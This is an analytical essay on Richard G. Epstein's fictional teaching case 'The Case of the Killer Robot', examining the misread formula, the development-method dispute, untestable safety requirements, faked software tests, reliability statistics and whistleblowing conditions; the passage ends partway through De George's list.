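# Software engineering failures in Richard G. Epstein's "The Case of the Killer Robot"

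## The case, the accident and the programming error

*The Case of the Killer Robot* is a fictional teaching case about software engineering and computer ethics. Richard G. Epstein, a computer scientist at West Chester University in Pennsylvania, wrote it for undergraduates, and its copyright dates are 1989 and 1994. In the story, an industrial robot, the Robbie CX30, kills its operator, and a prosecutor charges one of the robot's programmers with manslaughter. Seven newspaper articles, a journal paper and a magazine interview then recount the history of the project that produced the robot.

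The Robbie CX30 is a safety-critical system, meaning that its failure can injure or kill people. Testing cannot show that a large program will behave properly in every state it might reach, so somebody has to decide when the program is good enough to release. Epstein names that decision as a major theme of the case.

Epstein helped write Computing Curricula 1991, a set of recommendations for American degrees, which asked undergraduate programmes to introduce students to computer ethics. His response was to teach ethics as part of the technical material. He explained this design in a 1994 conference paper, which is listed in OEC's *Richard G. Epstein*, a note in the Online Ethics Center's archive of teaching cases. One detailed scenario introduces the main ideas of software engineering and the ethical problems that come with them. Students start with a single piece of bad code and only gradually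 learn about the other causes of the accident. Epstein hoped that they would come to see software development as a social process.

Epstein expanded the text over several years. Its copyright begins in 1989, but the accident takes place in 1992 and one article quotes a code of ethics that was still a draft that year, so he must have revised the text after 1989. By 1994 it was about 70 pages long. He then published a conference paper, *Latest developments in the killer robot computer ethics scenario* (Epstein, 1995), and a book with Wiley, *The Case of the Killer Robot* (Epstein, 1996), which added more than 25 articles. One was a story about the future. In *Stories and Plays about Ethical and Social Implications of AI*, Epstein (2000) recalled that a reviewer asked for more like it, which led him to write a series of stories and plays. Several professors also told him that their classes had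 performed the killer robot scripts as dramatic readings.

### From one programmer to a company

The dead man, Bart Matthews, worked for Cybernetics, Inc., which bought the robot from Silicon Techtronics. In the first article, the prosecutor blames Randy Samuels, who wrote the code for the arm's motion, for a careless mistake. The code was wrong, and no later witness disputes that. But the other eight documents introduce more and more people who could have kept the mistake from killing anyone.

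Ray Johnson, chief of the Robotics Division, had warned that "heads would roll" if the late project missed its deadline. Sam Reynolds, the project manager, had a background in payroll and inventory software and insisted on the waterfall model, in which development runs through fixed stages with little chance to revise earlier decisions. He fired Jan Anderson, a programmer who wanted real operators to try an early version, two weeks after she put her objections in writing. Samuels's supporters then produce the requirements document, the agreed statement of what the robot must do. It also served as the contract with Cybernetics and included a promise that the robot would not hurt its operator. A professor of interface design argues in the journal paper that a better operator console (the screen, keyboard and menus Matthews used to command the robot) would have let him stop the arm in time.

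The last two news articles are about testing. Cindy Yardley, a software tester, admits that she faked the results for Samuels's code at Johnson's request, and Max Worthington, the company's chief security officer, gives reporters the e-mails that prove it. In the closing interview, Harry Yoder, a professor of ethics, traces the pressure to Michael Waterson, the company's president.

Yoder separates responsibility from guilt, which is for the courts to decide. In Yoder's view, a person is responsible for the death if his or her actions helped to cause it, so Samuels is no less responsible because Johnson is responsible too. The spokeswoman for Samuels's supporters insists instead that either the programmer or management must answer for the death. Yoder's view fits real software better. Heron (2016), in *Ethics in Computer Science*, an encyclopedia chapter that discusses the case, observes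 that the author of a failed module can nearly always point to other layers, such as the operating system, the compiler or the surrounding program. Heron adds that even where one person carries most of the blame, others have contributed.

Epstein invented all of this and meant some of it as a joke. *About the Killer Robot Papers*, the introduction to an online archive of the text, makes clear that everyone in it is fictitious except two computer scientists whom a character cites. The interface professor's references include his own book, published by Vanity Press. Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, credits Epstein with a wry sense of humour. His humour also serves to warn students against the experts. The physicist who reads the formulas declares Samuels guilty, while the interface specialist would put the interface designer on trial. The professor of software testing is sure that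 honest tests would have saved Matthews, and the ethicist wonders whether anyone at the company had studied ethics.

The witnesses are no more reliable. Much of the inside story comes from an anonymous employee whom the newspaper calls Martha. Martha turns out to be Worthington, whose job included secretly monitoring his colleagues' e-mail. In the early articles, the robot crushes Matthews's skull against a wall, but the interface professor, who has seen the police photographs, says Matthews was decapitated. Most of the documents date the death to May, but one dates it to April. Reynolds's lawyer says that Reynolds knew the arm software was faulty, yet Yardley remembers Johnson telling her to keep the faked tests from Reynolds. Both accounts can be true, but only if Reynolds knew the robot was defective when it shipped and did not know its tests had been faked.

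With a real accident, investigators could check such conflicts against logs and wreckage. Epstein's case is invented, so questions his text leaves open have no answer. Computing Cases' *Don't get stuck using just one type of case*, a guide for teachers, classes the killer robot as hypothetical, "thick" (rich in detail), concerned with big and bad news, and told from the standpoint of an outside judge. By the guide's categories, the case of the Therac-25, a real radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, differs only in being historical. An author who invents a case can arrange events to bring out the issues he wants, but the case loses much of the force of real events. The killer robot can therefore show how several failures might combine to kill someone, but not how often they do. Heron accordingly advises teachers to supplement fictional cases with real ones.

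### A rate read as an average

The prosecutor's "smoking gun" is a sheet of yellow legal paper on which the project physicist had written three formulas, one for each direction the arm could move. In the opening article, *Silicon Valley Programmer Indicted For Manslaughter*, a physics professor compares the formulas with Samuels's code and sees the error at once. Samuels had misread the dots over x, y and z as bars, which look much like dots in hasty handwriting. In physics, a dot over a letter means a rate of change and a bar means an average, so if y is a position, ẏ is the velocity and ȳ is the average position.

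Epstein never prints the formulas, so nobody can work out exactly what the faulty code made the arm do. The textbook equation for a damped spring can stand in for them. This example is not Epstein's, and its numbers are arbitrary. Let y be the arm's distance from the point where it should come to rest:

m·ÿ = −k·y − c·ẏ

Here m is the arm's mass and ÿ is its acceleration. The term −k·y pulls the arm back towards its resting point, but with this term alone the arm would swing forever. The term −c·ẏ opposes the arm's motion, so it damps the swing until the arm is still.

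Now put ȳ, the average position over the last T seconds, where ẏ belongs. An average over the recent past lags behind the present. For small T it is roughly the position half of T ago, or y − (T/2)·ẏ, and the equation becomes:

m·ÿ = −(k + c)·y + (cT/2)·ẏ

The sign of the velocity term has flipped, so the term now pushes the arm in the direction it is already moving, and each swing is a little wider than the last.

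With m = 1, k = 100 and c = 4 in metric units, and T = 0.1 seconds, a swing shrinks to less than 2 per cent of its original size in two seconds under the correct equation. Under the faulty one, it doubles about every 7.5 seconds. (The approximation above gives 6.9 seconds; the exact average gives the longer figure.) A one-millimetre swing would grow to about a quarter of a metre in a minute, but after ten seconds it would still measure less than three millimetres, so a short trial run might look fine.

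The spring example does not fit the story in every respect. In the equation, any small knock would set off the violent motion. But Matthews had been working with the same robot for about two months before it killed him, and according to Reynolds's lawyer, Johnson believed that only very unlikely conditions could trigger the motion. Perhaps the robot used Samuels's formulas only in certain situations, or perhaps other parts of the control software usually limited the error's effect.

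Checking the units would have exposed the mistake in the spring equation without any knowledge of robots. The damping constant c is in kilograms per second, so multiplying it by a velocity gives a force, like the other terms, while multiplying it by an average position gives a momentum, which cannot be added to a force. However, if every term in the physicist's formulas contained exactly one dotted letter, changing all the dots to bars would have left the terms consistent with one another. Only a comparison with the units expected for the result would then have revealed the error. heise's *Learning from software errors*, which discusses a space probe lost to a mix-up of metric and imperial units, similarly warns that tests can pass as long as the units are consistently wrong.

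Samuels's programming language, C, would not have helped him either, because it treats both a velocity and a position as plain numbers. Researchers have since built tools that infer physical units in robot programs. One such tool, run on 213 open-source systems, found inconsistent units in 11 per cent of them, and 87 per cent of its high-confidence warnings were correct.

A missing mark over a letter also helped destroy a real spacecraft. In July 1962, the rocket carrying the first American spacecraft meant for Venus veered off course, and a safety officer destroyed it less than five minutes after launch. NASA's *Mariner 1* traces the loss to a fault in a guidance antenna together with a missing bar over the letter R, for radius, in an equation. Vice's *Sometimes a typo means you need to blow up your spacecraft* gives the full symbol as R-dot-bar, a smoothed rate of change, so the equation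 involved both of the marks that Samuels confused. Samuels averaged where he should have taken a rate, whereas the Mariner program took a rate without averaging it. The program therefore treated ordinary fluctuations as real changes in speed and steered to correct them. It had guided earlier launches safely despite the same error, because the hardware had not failed. Robbie's months of normal operation are therefore believable, but they were poor evidence that the code was sound.

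### Why the mistake survived

Samuels knew that something was wrong after Yardley's first test of his function swing_arm() gave bad results. He replied that he had checked the formula "over and over again". This rechecking could not reveal the error, because a programmer who misreads a dot as a bar will find that the code matches the formula every time he compares them.

So he looked elsewhere. The function called 14 others, and he confessed to Yardley that he had copied five of them verbatim from PACKSTAT 1-2-3, a commercial statistics package. He asked whether they could be the problem and begged her not to tell anyone. Epstein never reveals whether the five routines worked properly. The copying broke copyright law, but the secrecy mattered more for safety, because nobody can properly review code while its author is hiding where it came from. The routines may have calculated the averages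 Samuels thought he needed. If so, a colleague who asked why a robot arm needed code from a statistics package might have found the error in minutes.

In a code review, programmers read and discuss a colleague's code. Three reviewers met Samuels to go through the module that later failed. When one of them remarked that he had used an inefficient algorithm, Samuels turned red, shouted obscenities and left, and he never came back. After hearing the newspaper's interviews with Samuels's co-workers, a professor of software psychology says that he had missed the spirit of "egoless programming", the idea that code belongs to the team and that its author should welcome criticism.

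The diagnosis seems fair but incomplete, and one co-worker also remembers Samuels spending nearly five days on a problem of hers. The readers' conduct deserves as much attention. They sent him a memo about the faster algorithm, which he eventually adopted, but the algorithm's speed had nothing to do with the accident. The review seems to have ended there. Nobody in the story mentions a second meeting or says whether any of the readers had compared the code with the physicist's formulas. If one angry author could end a review, the company had no dependable process for reviewing its most dangerous code.

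Yoder thinks the press has missed the most important point about Samuels, his lack of domain knowledge. This means knowledge of the field in which the software is used, here the mechanics of a robot arm. Samuels could program but knew little physics, and Yoder has no doubt that a programmer who knew physics would probably have kept Matthews alive. He wonders whether Samuels avoided reviews to hide this gap in his knowledge. He doubts that the manslaughter charge will stand, and thinks the prosecutor's best chance is to show that Samuels deliberately deceived his employer about what he knew. A banner on Samuels's wall offers some support for the view that he programmed formulas without asking what they were for: "You give me the specification and I'll give you the computation."

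Yoder is probably too confident. The physics professor spotted the error immediately, but this was after a death, when a reporter showed him the formulas and the code and asked whether they matched. People who built rocket guidance for a living missed the Mariner error. Domain knowledge makes such an error less likely, but a second person with the same knowledge still has to check the work.

Silicon Techtronics already employed that second person, the physicist who wrote the formulas. The physicist could have read the code, or worked out by hand how the arm should move in one simple case so that Samuels could check his results against it. No one in the story asks for either. Yoder suggests that Samuels may even have told his managers that the work was beyond him, and that they may have dismissed the concern. Reynolds was responsible for arranging such a check, but he had no background in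 robotics and had to meet Johnson's deadline.

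## Deadline, staffing, development method and requirements

John Cramer, who had managed the CX10 and CX20, was due to lead the CX30 as well, but he died in a skydiving accident. Waterson replaced him with Reynolds, whom he transferred from the Data Processing Division against Johnson's advice. The newspaper's sources say this was purely to save money, since a transfer was cheaper than hiring a manager from outside. Waterson also distrusted outsiders because he thought they took too long to learn "the Silicon Techtronics way of doing things".

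Reynolds knew how the company worked but was not familiar with its robots. A manager can run a project in a new field by leaving the technical choices to people who know it, but Martha says that Reynolds also considered himself a technical expert. Three weeks after his transfer, he was arguing with his new team about how to build the software.

### Waterfall or prototype

The argument can be dated to December 1990 by counting back from the accident in May 1992. Reynolds wanted the waterfall model, which had served him well for three decades in data processing. The model suits that work because the rules of a payroll, for example, exist before the program does, and an analyst can write them down.

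Anderson, who had a lot of experience with user interfaces, wanted to use the prototyping model, in which users try an early working version to help settle the requirements. She argued in a memo that Robbie's operator would have to interact with the robot constantly, so the interface could not be "designed as an afterthought". Reynolds called prototyping a fad and formal analysis of the interface a waste of time. A week after the meeting, he circulated a plan that Anderson described as the waterfall model "right out of a textbook".

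In Epstein's *A Conversation with Dr. Harry Yoder*, the ethicist complains that the company chose the waterfall model because of the manager's background rather than the model's merits. The complaint is fair, but the waterfall model may still have been the right choice.

Reynolds could have consulted *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984), which reports an experiment in which seven teams wrote the same small program. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) describes the set-up. The teams were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had ten weeks in 1982 to build a tool for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams wrote a requirements specification and a design specification before the final program. The other three had to have a prototype running by the halfway point. The experimenters then tried each product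 and scored it from 0 to 10 on four qualities.

In 1990, Mathiassen and Stage supervised a repeat at Aalborg University in Denmark, where two teams mixed the methods based on which risks most needed resolving. The averages were:

| | Specifying, 1982 (four teams) | Prototyping, 1982 (three teams) | Mixed, 1990 (two teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
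| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

The 1982 results support Anderson on the interface. The prototyping teams produced programs that were easier to use and learn, with about 40 per cent less code and 45 per cent less work. But their programs did less and gave poorer protection against crashes and lost data, a serious drawback in software that controls a robot. Both groups averaged below 5 out of 10 for ease of use, so a prototype would not have guaranteed a good console.

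Seven teams is a small sample. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, so even if every prototyping team had beaten every specifying team, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 35. The prototyping teams also had more programming experience, averaging 53 months against 36. The mixed teams' high scores are weaker evidence still, because those teams had better computers and fewer competing courses, and two of their three judges were their own supervisors. The mixed teams also worked the longest hours, which would have been a drawback for a manager with a deadline.

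Reynolds could have made a better argument than calling prototypes a fad. In *Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry survey evidence that studying a problem early is beneficial. Among 25 NASA projects, those that spent about 4 per cent of their development cost on initial study overran their budgets by as much as 165 per cent, while those that spent 23 per cent overran by as little as 20 per cent. Kwan and Berry suggest that longer study may have produced better estimates and fewer costly errors.

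They also describe a student who spent nearly five months, instead of the planned two, specifying a drawing program. She went through 11 versions of its user manual, then coded and tested the program so quickly that she still finished on time. However, her customer already knew what he wanted because he had used earlier students' prototypes, so the example supports Anderson as much as Reynolds.

The Robbie team probably should have used both methods. The physics of the arm was well understood and suited a written specification. Nobody knew how an operator would cope with the console in an emergency, and a prototype could have helped the team find out. The test would have needed a staged emergency, because an operator trying out routine tasks might never have had to stop the arm. A mock-up of the console would also not have exposed Samuels's misread formulas.

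Developers of safety-critical systems have since moved towards such mixtures. Maqsood, Choma and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Application of Agile Software Development Process Models*, reviewed 72 studies of agile methods, in which developers build software in short cycles and are open to changes along the way. They found that these methods need adapting for safety-critical work and that combining them with traditional stages looks most promising. Only two of the studies were experiments.

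*When Continuous Delivery Is Not an Option* (2025) cites earlier research on why the combination is difficult. If requirements keep changing and documentation is light, a team will struggle to trace each safety requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it.

In *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, Umer (2025) compares two flight-control projects for the same aircraft, both subject to the strictest level of the aviation software standard. One team used the waterfall model to build a system for avoiding collisions with the ground. The other built autopilot functions using Scrum, an agile method with short cycles called sprints, and had a pilot help set the requirements. When tests showed the aircraft pitching too much in turbulence, the Scrum team halved the permitted altitude error within the same sprint. It found defects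 after 6 days on average, compared with 24 for the waterfall team. After release, two defects surfaced in the waterfall team's software and none in the Scrum team's.

Umer's larger claims are less convincing. The Scrum project had less than half as many defects per detailed requirement, but its team had split 18 system requirements into 74 detailed ones, while the waterfall team had split 12 into 22. Both projects had about one defect per system requirement. The reported effort of 17 hours per detailed requirement comes to about 1,260 hours for the Scrum project, or 45 hours each for 28 people over seven months, so it cannot include all of their work. Still, many Scrum team members said that under the waterfall model, pilots had often commented only during final testing, when changes were expensive. Anderson had predicted the same problem for Robbie's operators.

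### Twenty programmers in June

By June 1991 the project was six months behind schedule. Reynolds had issued his plan only six months earlier, so unless the schedule dated from Cramer's time, the team had fallen a month behind for every month it worked. Johnson shouted at Reynolds loudly enough for people down the hall to hear, and told him to finish by 1 January.

Johnson was under pressure himself. His division had lost money throughout its six years, and nobody had expected the experimental CX10 and CX20 to make any. If the CX30 failed, Silicon Techtronics would leave industrial robotics. In a later e-mail, Johnson told Reynolds that everything he was doing was meant to save the division's jobs. He called its staff his family and said Waterson saw them as "just corporate fat".

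Nobody in the story works out whether the team could finish by January. Yoder infers that Johnson thought they could do so only if the software had bugs. Johnson's "Ivory Snow theory", that robot software need be no purer than soap flakes, gave him a reason to accept them. The company had negotiated the delivery date with Cybernetics, but no one asks for more time. The threat to close the division also gave the employees best placed to find faults a reason to keep quiet, because reporting a serious fault late in the year would have put every colleague's job at risk.

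Johnson's remedy was to add twenty programmers on 12 June. He came from hardware manufacturing, where a second assembly line can double output. Martha objects that "you can't speed up a software project by adding more people." Software engineers call this Brooks's law, after Fred Brooks, a former IBM manager who wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to teach the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

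Communication work also grows faster than the team, because a team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to communicate. Samuels's team had about a dozen members, who formed about 66 pairs. Adding twenty people makes about 32 members and 496 pairs, which is more than seven times as many pairs for less than three times the staff.

Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair needs an hour a week to coordinate. In the team of twelve, each person spends 11 hours talking and has 29 left, which gives the team 348 hours for other work. In the team of 32, each person spends 31 hours talking and has 9 left, for a total of 288, so the larger team gets less done. If each pair needs only half an hour, the larger team has more hours left, 784 against 414, but that is less than double with more than two and a half times the staff. Neither calculation includes time spent on teaching.

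Most large projects avoid this by dividing into groups, so that few people need to talk to everyone. Reynolds's team would have found that hard. Its members described it as democratic, with an equal say for all, and almost all of them worked on the software from beginning to end. They would also have needed clear requirements to set clear boundaries between parts of the work.

Reynolds avoided the burden of absorbing new staff by leaving the newcomers out of the work, so he gained nothing from them. They "spent six months reading manuals", Martha says, and most knew nothing about robots. Paying twenty people for six and a half months is equivalent to paying one person for nearly eleven years, which must have far exceeded what Waterson saved by not hiring a robotics manager.

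The newcomers could still have been useful without joining the team. None of the twenty had ever operated the robot, so each could have sat at the console and tried to stop a simulated runaway arm. They were not factory operators, but if programmers could not stop it, Matthews had little chance. The company evidently could build a simulator with a complete console, because it gave one to the interface professor after the accident.

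### A promise with no number in it

*Silicon Techtronics Promised To Deliver a Safe Robot* quotes two safety clauses from the requirements document for every CX30 customer. Both are non-functional requirements, which constrain how the system operates, for example by limiting danger or delay. The first promises that the robot will be safe to operate and, even under exceptional conditions, "will cause no bodily injury to the human operator". The second requires that, when an exceptional condition might cause injury, the operator be able to enter command codes that stop the robot "long before bodily injury can actually occur".

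The two clauses are inconsistent. An exceptional condition is an abnormal event that the software must detect and report, and the document's examples include violent arm motion and operator error. Typing the wrong codes is therefore an exceptional condition, and the first clause guarantees that nobody will get hurt even then. But under the other clause, safety in a dangerous situation depends on the operator typing the right codes.

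The first clause is also impossible to verify, because no number of injury-free tests can prove that an injury will never happen. The other would be testable if it gave a time, but "long before" could mean a second or a minute, and the clause does not specify when to start counting. In the interface professor's reconstruction, about two and a half minutes passed between the first error message and the fatal blow. Silicon Techtronics could argue that this was ample time to enter the codes and that it had kept its promise, while Matthews's widow could reply that he noticed the danger only in the last minute.

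Reynolds had evidently complained about this, because Johnson agrees in his e-mail that the non-functional requirements are "too vague in places". Johnson adds that ideally they would "quantify the amount of time it would take the operator to stop the robot", but that it is too late to renegotiate the requirements or design new tests. He also reassures Reynolds that the operator will be able to abort any motion at any time. Johnson was relying on the operator to make up for flawed software, even though he admitted that nobody had established how quickly the operator could act.

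Johnson's excuse is weak. Cybernetics would hardly have objected to a stricter safety promise, and Johnson's company could have set itself a time limit and tested it without changing the contract. It lacked the time to do this before the deadline. Reynolds's method deserves some blame too. The waterfall model's rigidity is usually justified on the grounds that the team settles the requirements at the start, but his team accepted the rigidity without settling them, even though the requirements document ran to 1,245 pages.

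A testable version might read:

> When the software detects any condition listed in Section 5.2.4, the robot shall stop all arm motion within one second, without operator action. With this automatic stop switched off, an operator at the console shall be able to stop the arm within five seconds of the first warning. The vendor shall test both requirements on a simulator by presenting every listed condition without notice to twenty trained operators, and any late stop shall count as a failure.

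These numbers are illustrative. The real ones would depend on the arm's speed, its braking distance and the factory's layout, which is another reason not to give every customer the same wording. In the reconstruction, the arm began sweeping towards the console about 15 seconds before it reached the operator's area, so a five-second limit would have left a margin.

The new clause requires an automatic stop because tests with operators cannot rule out a high failure rate. Even if all twenty operators handle a given condition successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. An automatic stop was also feasible. According to Samuels's supporters, the software correctly recognised the violent motion that killed Matthews as condition 5.2.4.26. It then displayed a message and left the arm moving.

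Formal specification, which states requirements in mathematical notation, might have exposed the gap earlier, but Anderson recalled that Reynolds considered it another fad. Kwan and Berry describe a trial at British Aerospace in which two teams specified the same security device, one of them using a formal language as well as conventional methods. That team asked the customer about 60 questions, roughly eight of them about exceptional conditions. The conventional team asked about 40, roughly three of them about exceptional conditions. The team using the formal language spent about 25 per cent more effort. The trial did not record how many faults each team made, so it cannot show whether the extra questions led to safer software.

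Real projects have had similar trouble with requirements. In 1993 Robyn Lutz published a study of errors found during integration and system testing of the software for two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of Lutz's paper, 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. In about half of these (52 per cent for Voyager and 47 per cent for Galileo), the software had a required function but performed it incorrectly. Samuels's arm code would belong in this group.

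Lutz found that when software interacted wrongly with another part of the system, the usual cause was poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. Most other safety-related errors arose because developers had misunderstood or failed to recognise a requirement, and in nearly half of these cases the requirement was missing from the specification. In Epstein's story, Samuels misunderstood a formula a physicist had given him, and the requirements omitted the stopping time.

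These proportions may overstate the role of requirements in software errors generally, because Lutz studied errors that had survived until late testing. Earlier tests of individual components compare the code with its specification, so they tend to catch coding mistakes and miss mistakes in the specification. But errors that survive early testing are also the ones most likely to reach a customer.

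Lutz's advice included identifying hazards early, specifying how software should behave in unexpected conditions, and dividing responsibility among teams while encouraging informal communication between them. The last point complicates the usual answer to Brooks's law, which is to divide a project into groups so that fewer conversations are needed. Some of the lost conversations may be the ones that would have revealed a hazard.

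Even careful early work will not uncover every requirement. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that developers of complicated, highly interactive systems keep discovering requirements after the systems enter service. Reynolds's plan kept users away until very late, and Matthews was the first operator to use a CX30 in an industrial setting, so he would be the one to discover any requirement that became apparent only in real use.

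## Faked tests and the people who spoke up

The safety clauses in the requirements document were too vague to test, but the physicist's formulas specified exactly how the arm should move. Cindy Yardley tested Samuels's code, and it produced wrong results. A few days before the first robots shipped, she produced a document falsely showing that the code had passed.

### What the tests should have done

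In Epstein's *Software Engineer Challenges Authenticity of "Killer Robot" Software Tests*, Waterson asks Wesley Silber, a professor of software engineering, to investigate the company's testing. Silber's graduate student Sandra Henderson examines the unit tests, which test one component of a program by itself before programmers combine it with others. The company had a black-box set and a white-box set for Samuels's arm code.

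A black-box test compares a component's output with the expected output, without considering how the code works. For a robot arm, a tester might choose a starting position and speed, use the physicist's formulas to calculate where the arm should be a second later, and compare this with the program's answer. The expected answer must not come from the programmer. If Samuels had supplied it, his misreading would have affected both answers and the code would have passed. His own tests would therefore probably have missed this error, although Matthews's widow says he should have tested his own software.

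Testers design white-box tests from the code's structure. Henderson describes the aim both as covering every path through the component and as running every statement at least once, which are very different standards. A function with 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row has more than a million paths, but two tests can run every statement if every answer is yes in one and no in the other. Neither standard would have exposed Samuels's mistake by itself, because the faulty lines would have run normally and produced a number that somebody still had to recognize as wrong.

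Henderson says that a test succeeds when it finds a bug. By that standard, Yardley's original test succeeded. The company had a competent tester and tests that Henderson considered rigorous, and it knew before delivery that the arm code was faulty.

### How the fraud worked

Yardley gives her account in Epstein's *Silicon Techtronics Employee Admits Faking Software Tests*. Johnson called her to his office, told her to fake the results and said that Reynolds must not know. He assured her that the robot was safe and that a second version would fix "this Samuels problem" in about six months. He said that probably nobody would ever see the results, but he wanted them in case someone at Cybernetics or higher up in the company got curious. He also told her that if she refused, everyone in the division would lose their jobs.

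Yardley then ran a simulation instead of Samuels's code and put its results in the test document. She e-mailed the document to Johnson and asked whether they should tell Samuels. Johnson replied that the arrangement was "completely above board", but asked her to use a more secure form of communication in future.

Epstein does not explain what the simulation contained. Yardley may simply have made it print the expected answers. But if it calculated the arm's motion, she had a correct version of the calculation that Samuels got wrong, and comparing the two programs might have revealed his mistake.

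Henderson uncovered the fraud by running the company's own tests on the code it had delivered. Many of the outputs differed from those in the test document. Silber's team also found that Samuels had written the delivered code after the date of the supposed tests. Silber thought that either someone might have faked the tests, or the testers might have approved a correct version of the code and a colleague might then have shipped the wrong one. He recognised that the second explanation had a problem because nobody could say what had happened to the correct version.

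Yardley's e-mails establish that the tests were faked, but the company also had a problem keeping track of versions. If Samuels wrote the delivered code after the test date, even honest results would have described an older program. The company could have prevented this by recording the exact file tested in each test report and shipping only files with a passing report. To catch faked results, it would have needed a second person to repeat some of the tests, as Henderson did.

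Critics in the story object that Silber and his university had business ties with Silicon Techtronics. These ties give little reason to doubt his main finding, because it went against his client and anyone with the code and the tests could check it.

Silber is less convincing when he says that honest testing would have saved Matthews. Johnson already knew that the arm software was faulty and decided to deliver it anyway, so he would have learned nothing new from an honest report. The report could have saved Matthews only if it reached someone willing to stop the delivery, and the faked document made that less likely.

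Samuels's lawyer says his client expected thorough testing and learned only from Silber's report that it had not taken place. This may be true, since Yardley had to ask whether to tell Samuels about the simulation. But Samuels's e-mail to Yardley about swing_arm() shows that he knew the code gave wrong results. He should have asked whether a later version had passed.

### The Ivory Snow theory in numbers

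Johnson presented the Ivory Snow theory to the team with slides on 12 June 1991, according to *The Case of the Killer Robot*. He was right that large programs nearly always contain bugs, but he never explained what the soap's 99 and 44/100 per cent purity would measure in a program.

If "99.44 per cent pure" measured the share of correct lines, a program of 100,000 lines could contain 560 wrong ones. Samuels's error might have occupied only three lines, one for each direction of movement. The program would then be 99.997 per cent pure but could still kill someone. One wrong line can control the whole arm, unlike an impurity in soap, which makes up a tiny part of each wash.

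If the percentage meant successful uses, the chance of n uses without a failure would be 0.9944ⁿ, which drops below one half at n = 124. At one arm movement a minute, a failure would be more likely than not within about two hours.

The robot that killed Matthews almost certainly exceeded Johnson's standard of 99.44 per cent reliability. Matthews had used it for about two months, and Epstein mentions no earlier incident. If the arm made only 1,000 movements in that time, software that was 99.44 per cent reliable would have had about a 0.4 per cent chance of completing them without a failure.

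For a machine that runs for long periods, a failure rate per hour is more useful. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate r. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r, a tester must run the machine for long enough that a robot with rate r would have had only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding failure:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

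Silicon Techtronics shipped ten CX30s, so it could have shared the hours among them:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One robot, day and night | Ten robots, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 12.5 days |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 125 days |
| 1 per 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 342 years | 34 years |

Two months of eight-hour working days come to about 340 hours. Even 340 hours without a failure would justify 95 per cent confidence only that the robot failed less than once every 113 hours, or about once every three working weeks. Strictly, the count of hours also restarts whenever a programmer changes the code.

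In Epstein's closing interview, Yoder says that Johnson would be less to blame if his theory had been a real method for keeping failures within statistical limits. His example is cleanroom software engineering, which Harlan Mills and colleagues developed at IBM. Programmers check their code by reasoning about it, and separate testers then run it on random inputs that resemble normal use to estimate how often it will fail. The method would have given Johnson a defensible estimate of the failure rate. But random samples of normal use seldom include very unusual conditions, and Johnson was counting on those conditions not occurring. The team would also have needed tests specifically for violent arm motion.

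Yoder adds that selling imperfect software is acceptable only if the seller tells the customer about known bugs. If Cybernetics had known about the bugs, it could have refused the robot or kept people away from its arm. But Yoder's condition should go further, because the customer was a company and Matthews, the person in danger, needed to know too.

### Anderson, Yardley and Worthington

Anderson objected while the plan was still easy to change. She wrote to Reynolds, her own manager, so this was ordinary dissent rather than whistleblowing, which means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone outside the normal chain of command who can act on it. She had already lost the argument when Reynolds fired her on Christmas Eve. Firing her deprived the project of her experience and gave her colleagues a reason to keep their doubts quiet. Epstein does not say whether she appealed to Johnson, who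 had opposed Reynolds's appointment and might have listened.

Yardley had much stronger evidence of danger and less experience. She was just out of university, where she had learned how to test software but not what to do if a superior asked for a fake test. In her defence, she says she was protecting her co-workers' jobs and that Johnson misled her about the robot's safety. Yoder finds the first argument compelling only at first sight. He applies five informal tests from an ethics textbook, such as whether she would tell her mother or a television audience what she had done, and says she fails them all. He also suspects that she believed Johnson partly because she hoped to become a manager.

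The claim that Johnson misled Yardley is weak, because she had seen the code fail. Johnson had also admitted that the "Samuels problem" remained unsolved, and had told her to hide the fake from the project manager. She could have recorded the failure and left Johnson to approve the delivery in his own name. She might have lost her job, but he would have been answerable for the decision.

Worthington revealed far more than Anderson or Yardley, but only after Matthews was dead. The assistant who secretly monitored e-mail for him wrote a weekly summary for him and Waterson. Yardley and Johnson exchanged their messages a few days before delivery, more than four months before the accident. Epstein never says whether a weekly summary mentioned these messages. If one did, both men had time to prevent the death, and Waterson was lying when he said it had never occurred to him that there might be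 a problem with testing.

Yoder compares the monitoring to opening someone's letters or tapping a telephone, and calls it an abuse of power. The monitoring may also have made wrongdoing harder to trace, since Johnson suspected that e-mail was insecure and asked Yardley to avoid it. But Worthington's disclosure proved the fraud that Silber had suspected. Worthington was justified in publishing the relevant messages, even though he should not have been collecting them.

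### When whistleblowing is justified

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed five conditions for judging whether an employee should go public. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives them in roughly this form:

1. The organisation's product or policy will seriously harm users or other members of the public.
2. The employee has told an immediate superior about the threat and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
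3. The employee has tried the other internal channels, or as many as are reasonable given the danger.
4. The employee has evidence that would persuade an impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to think that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

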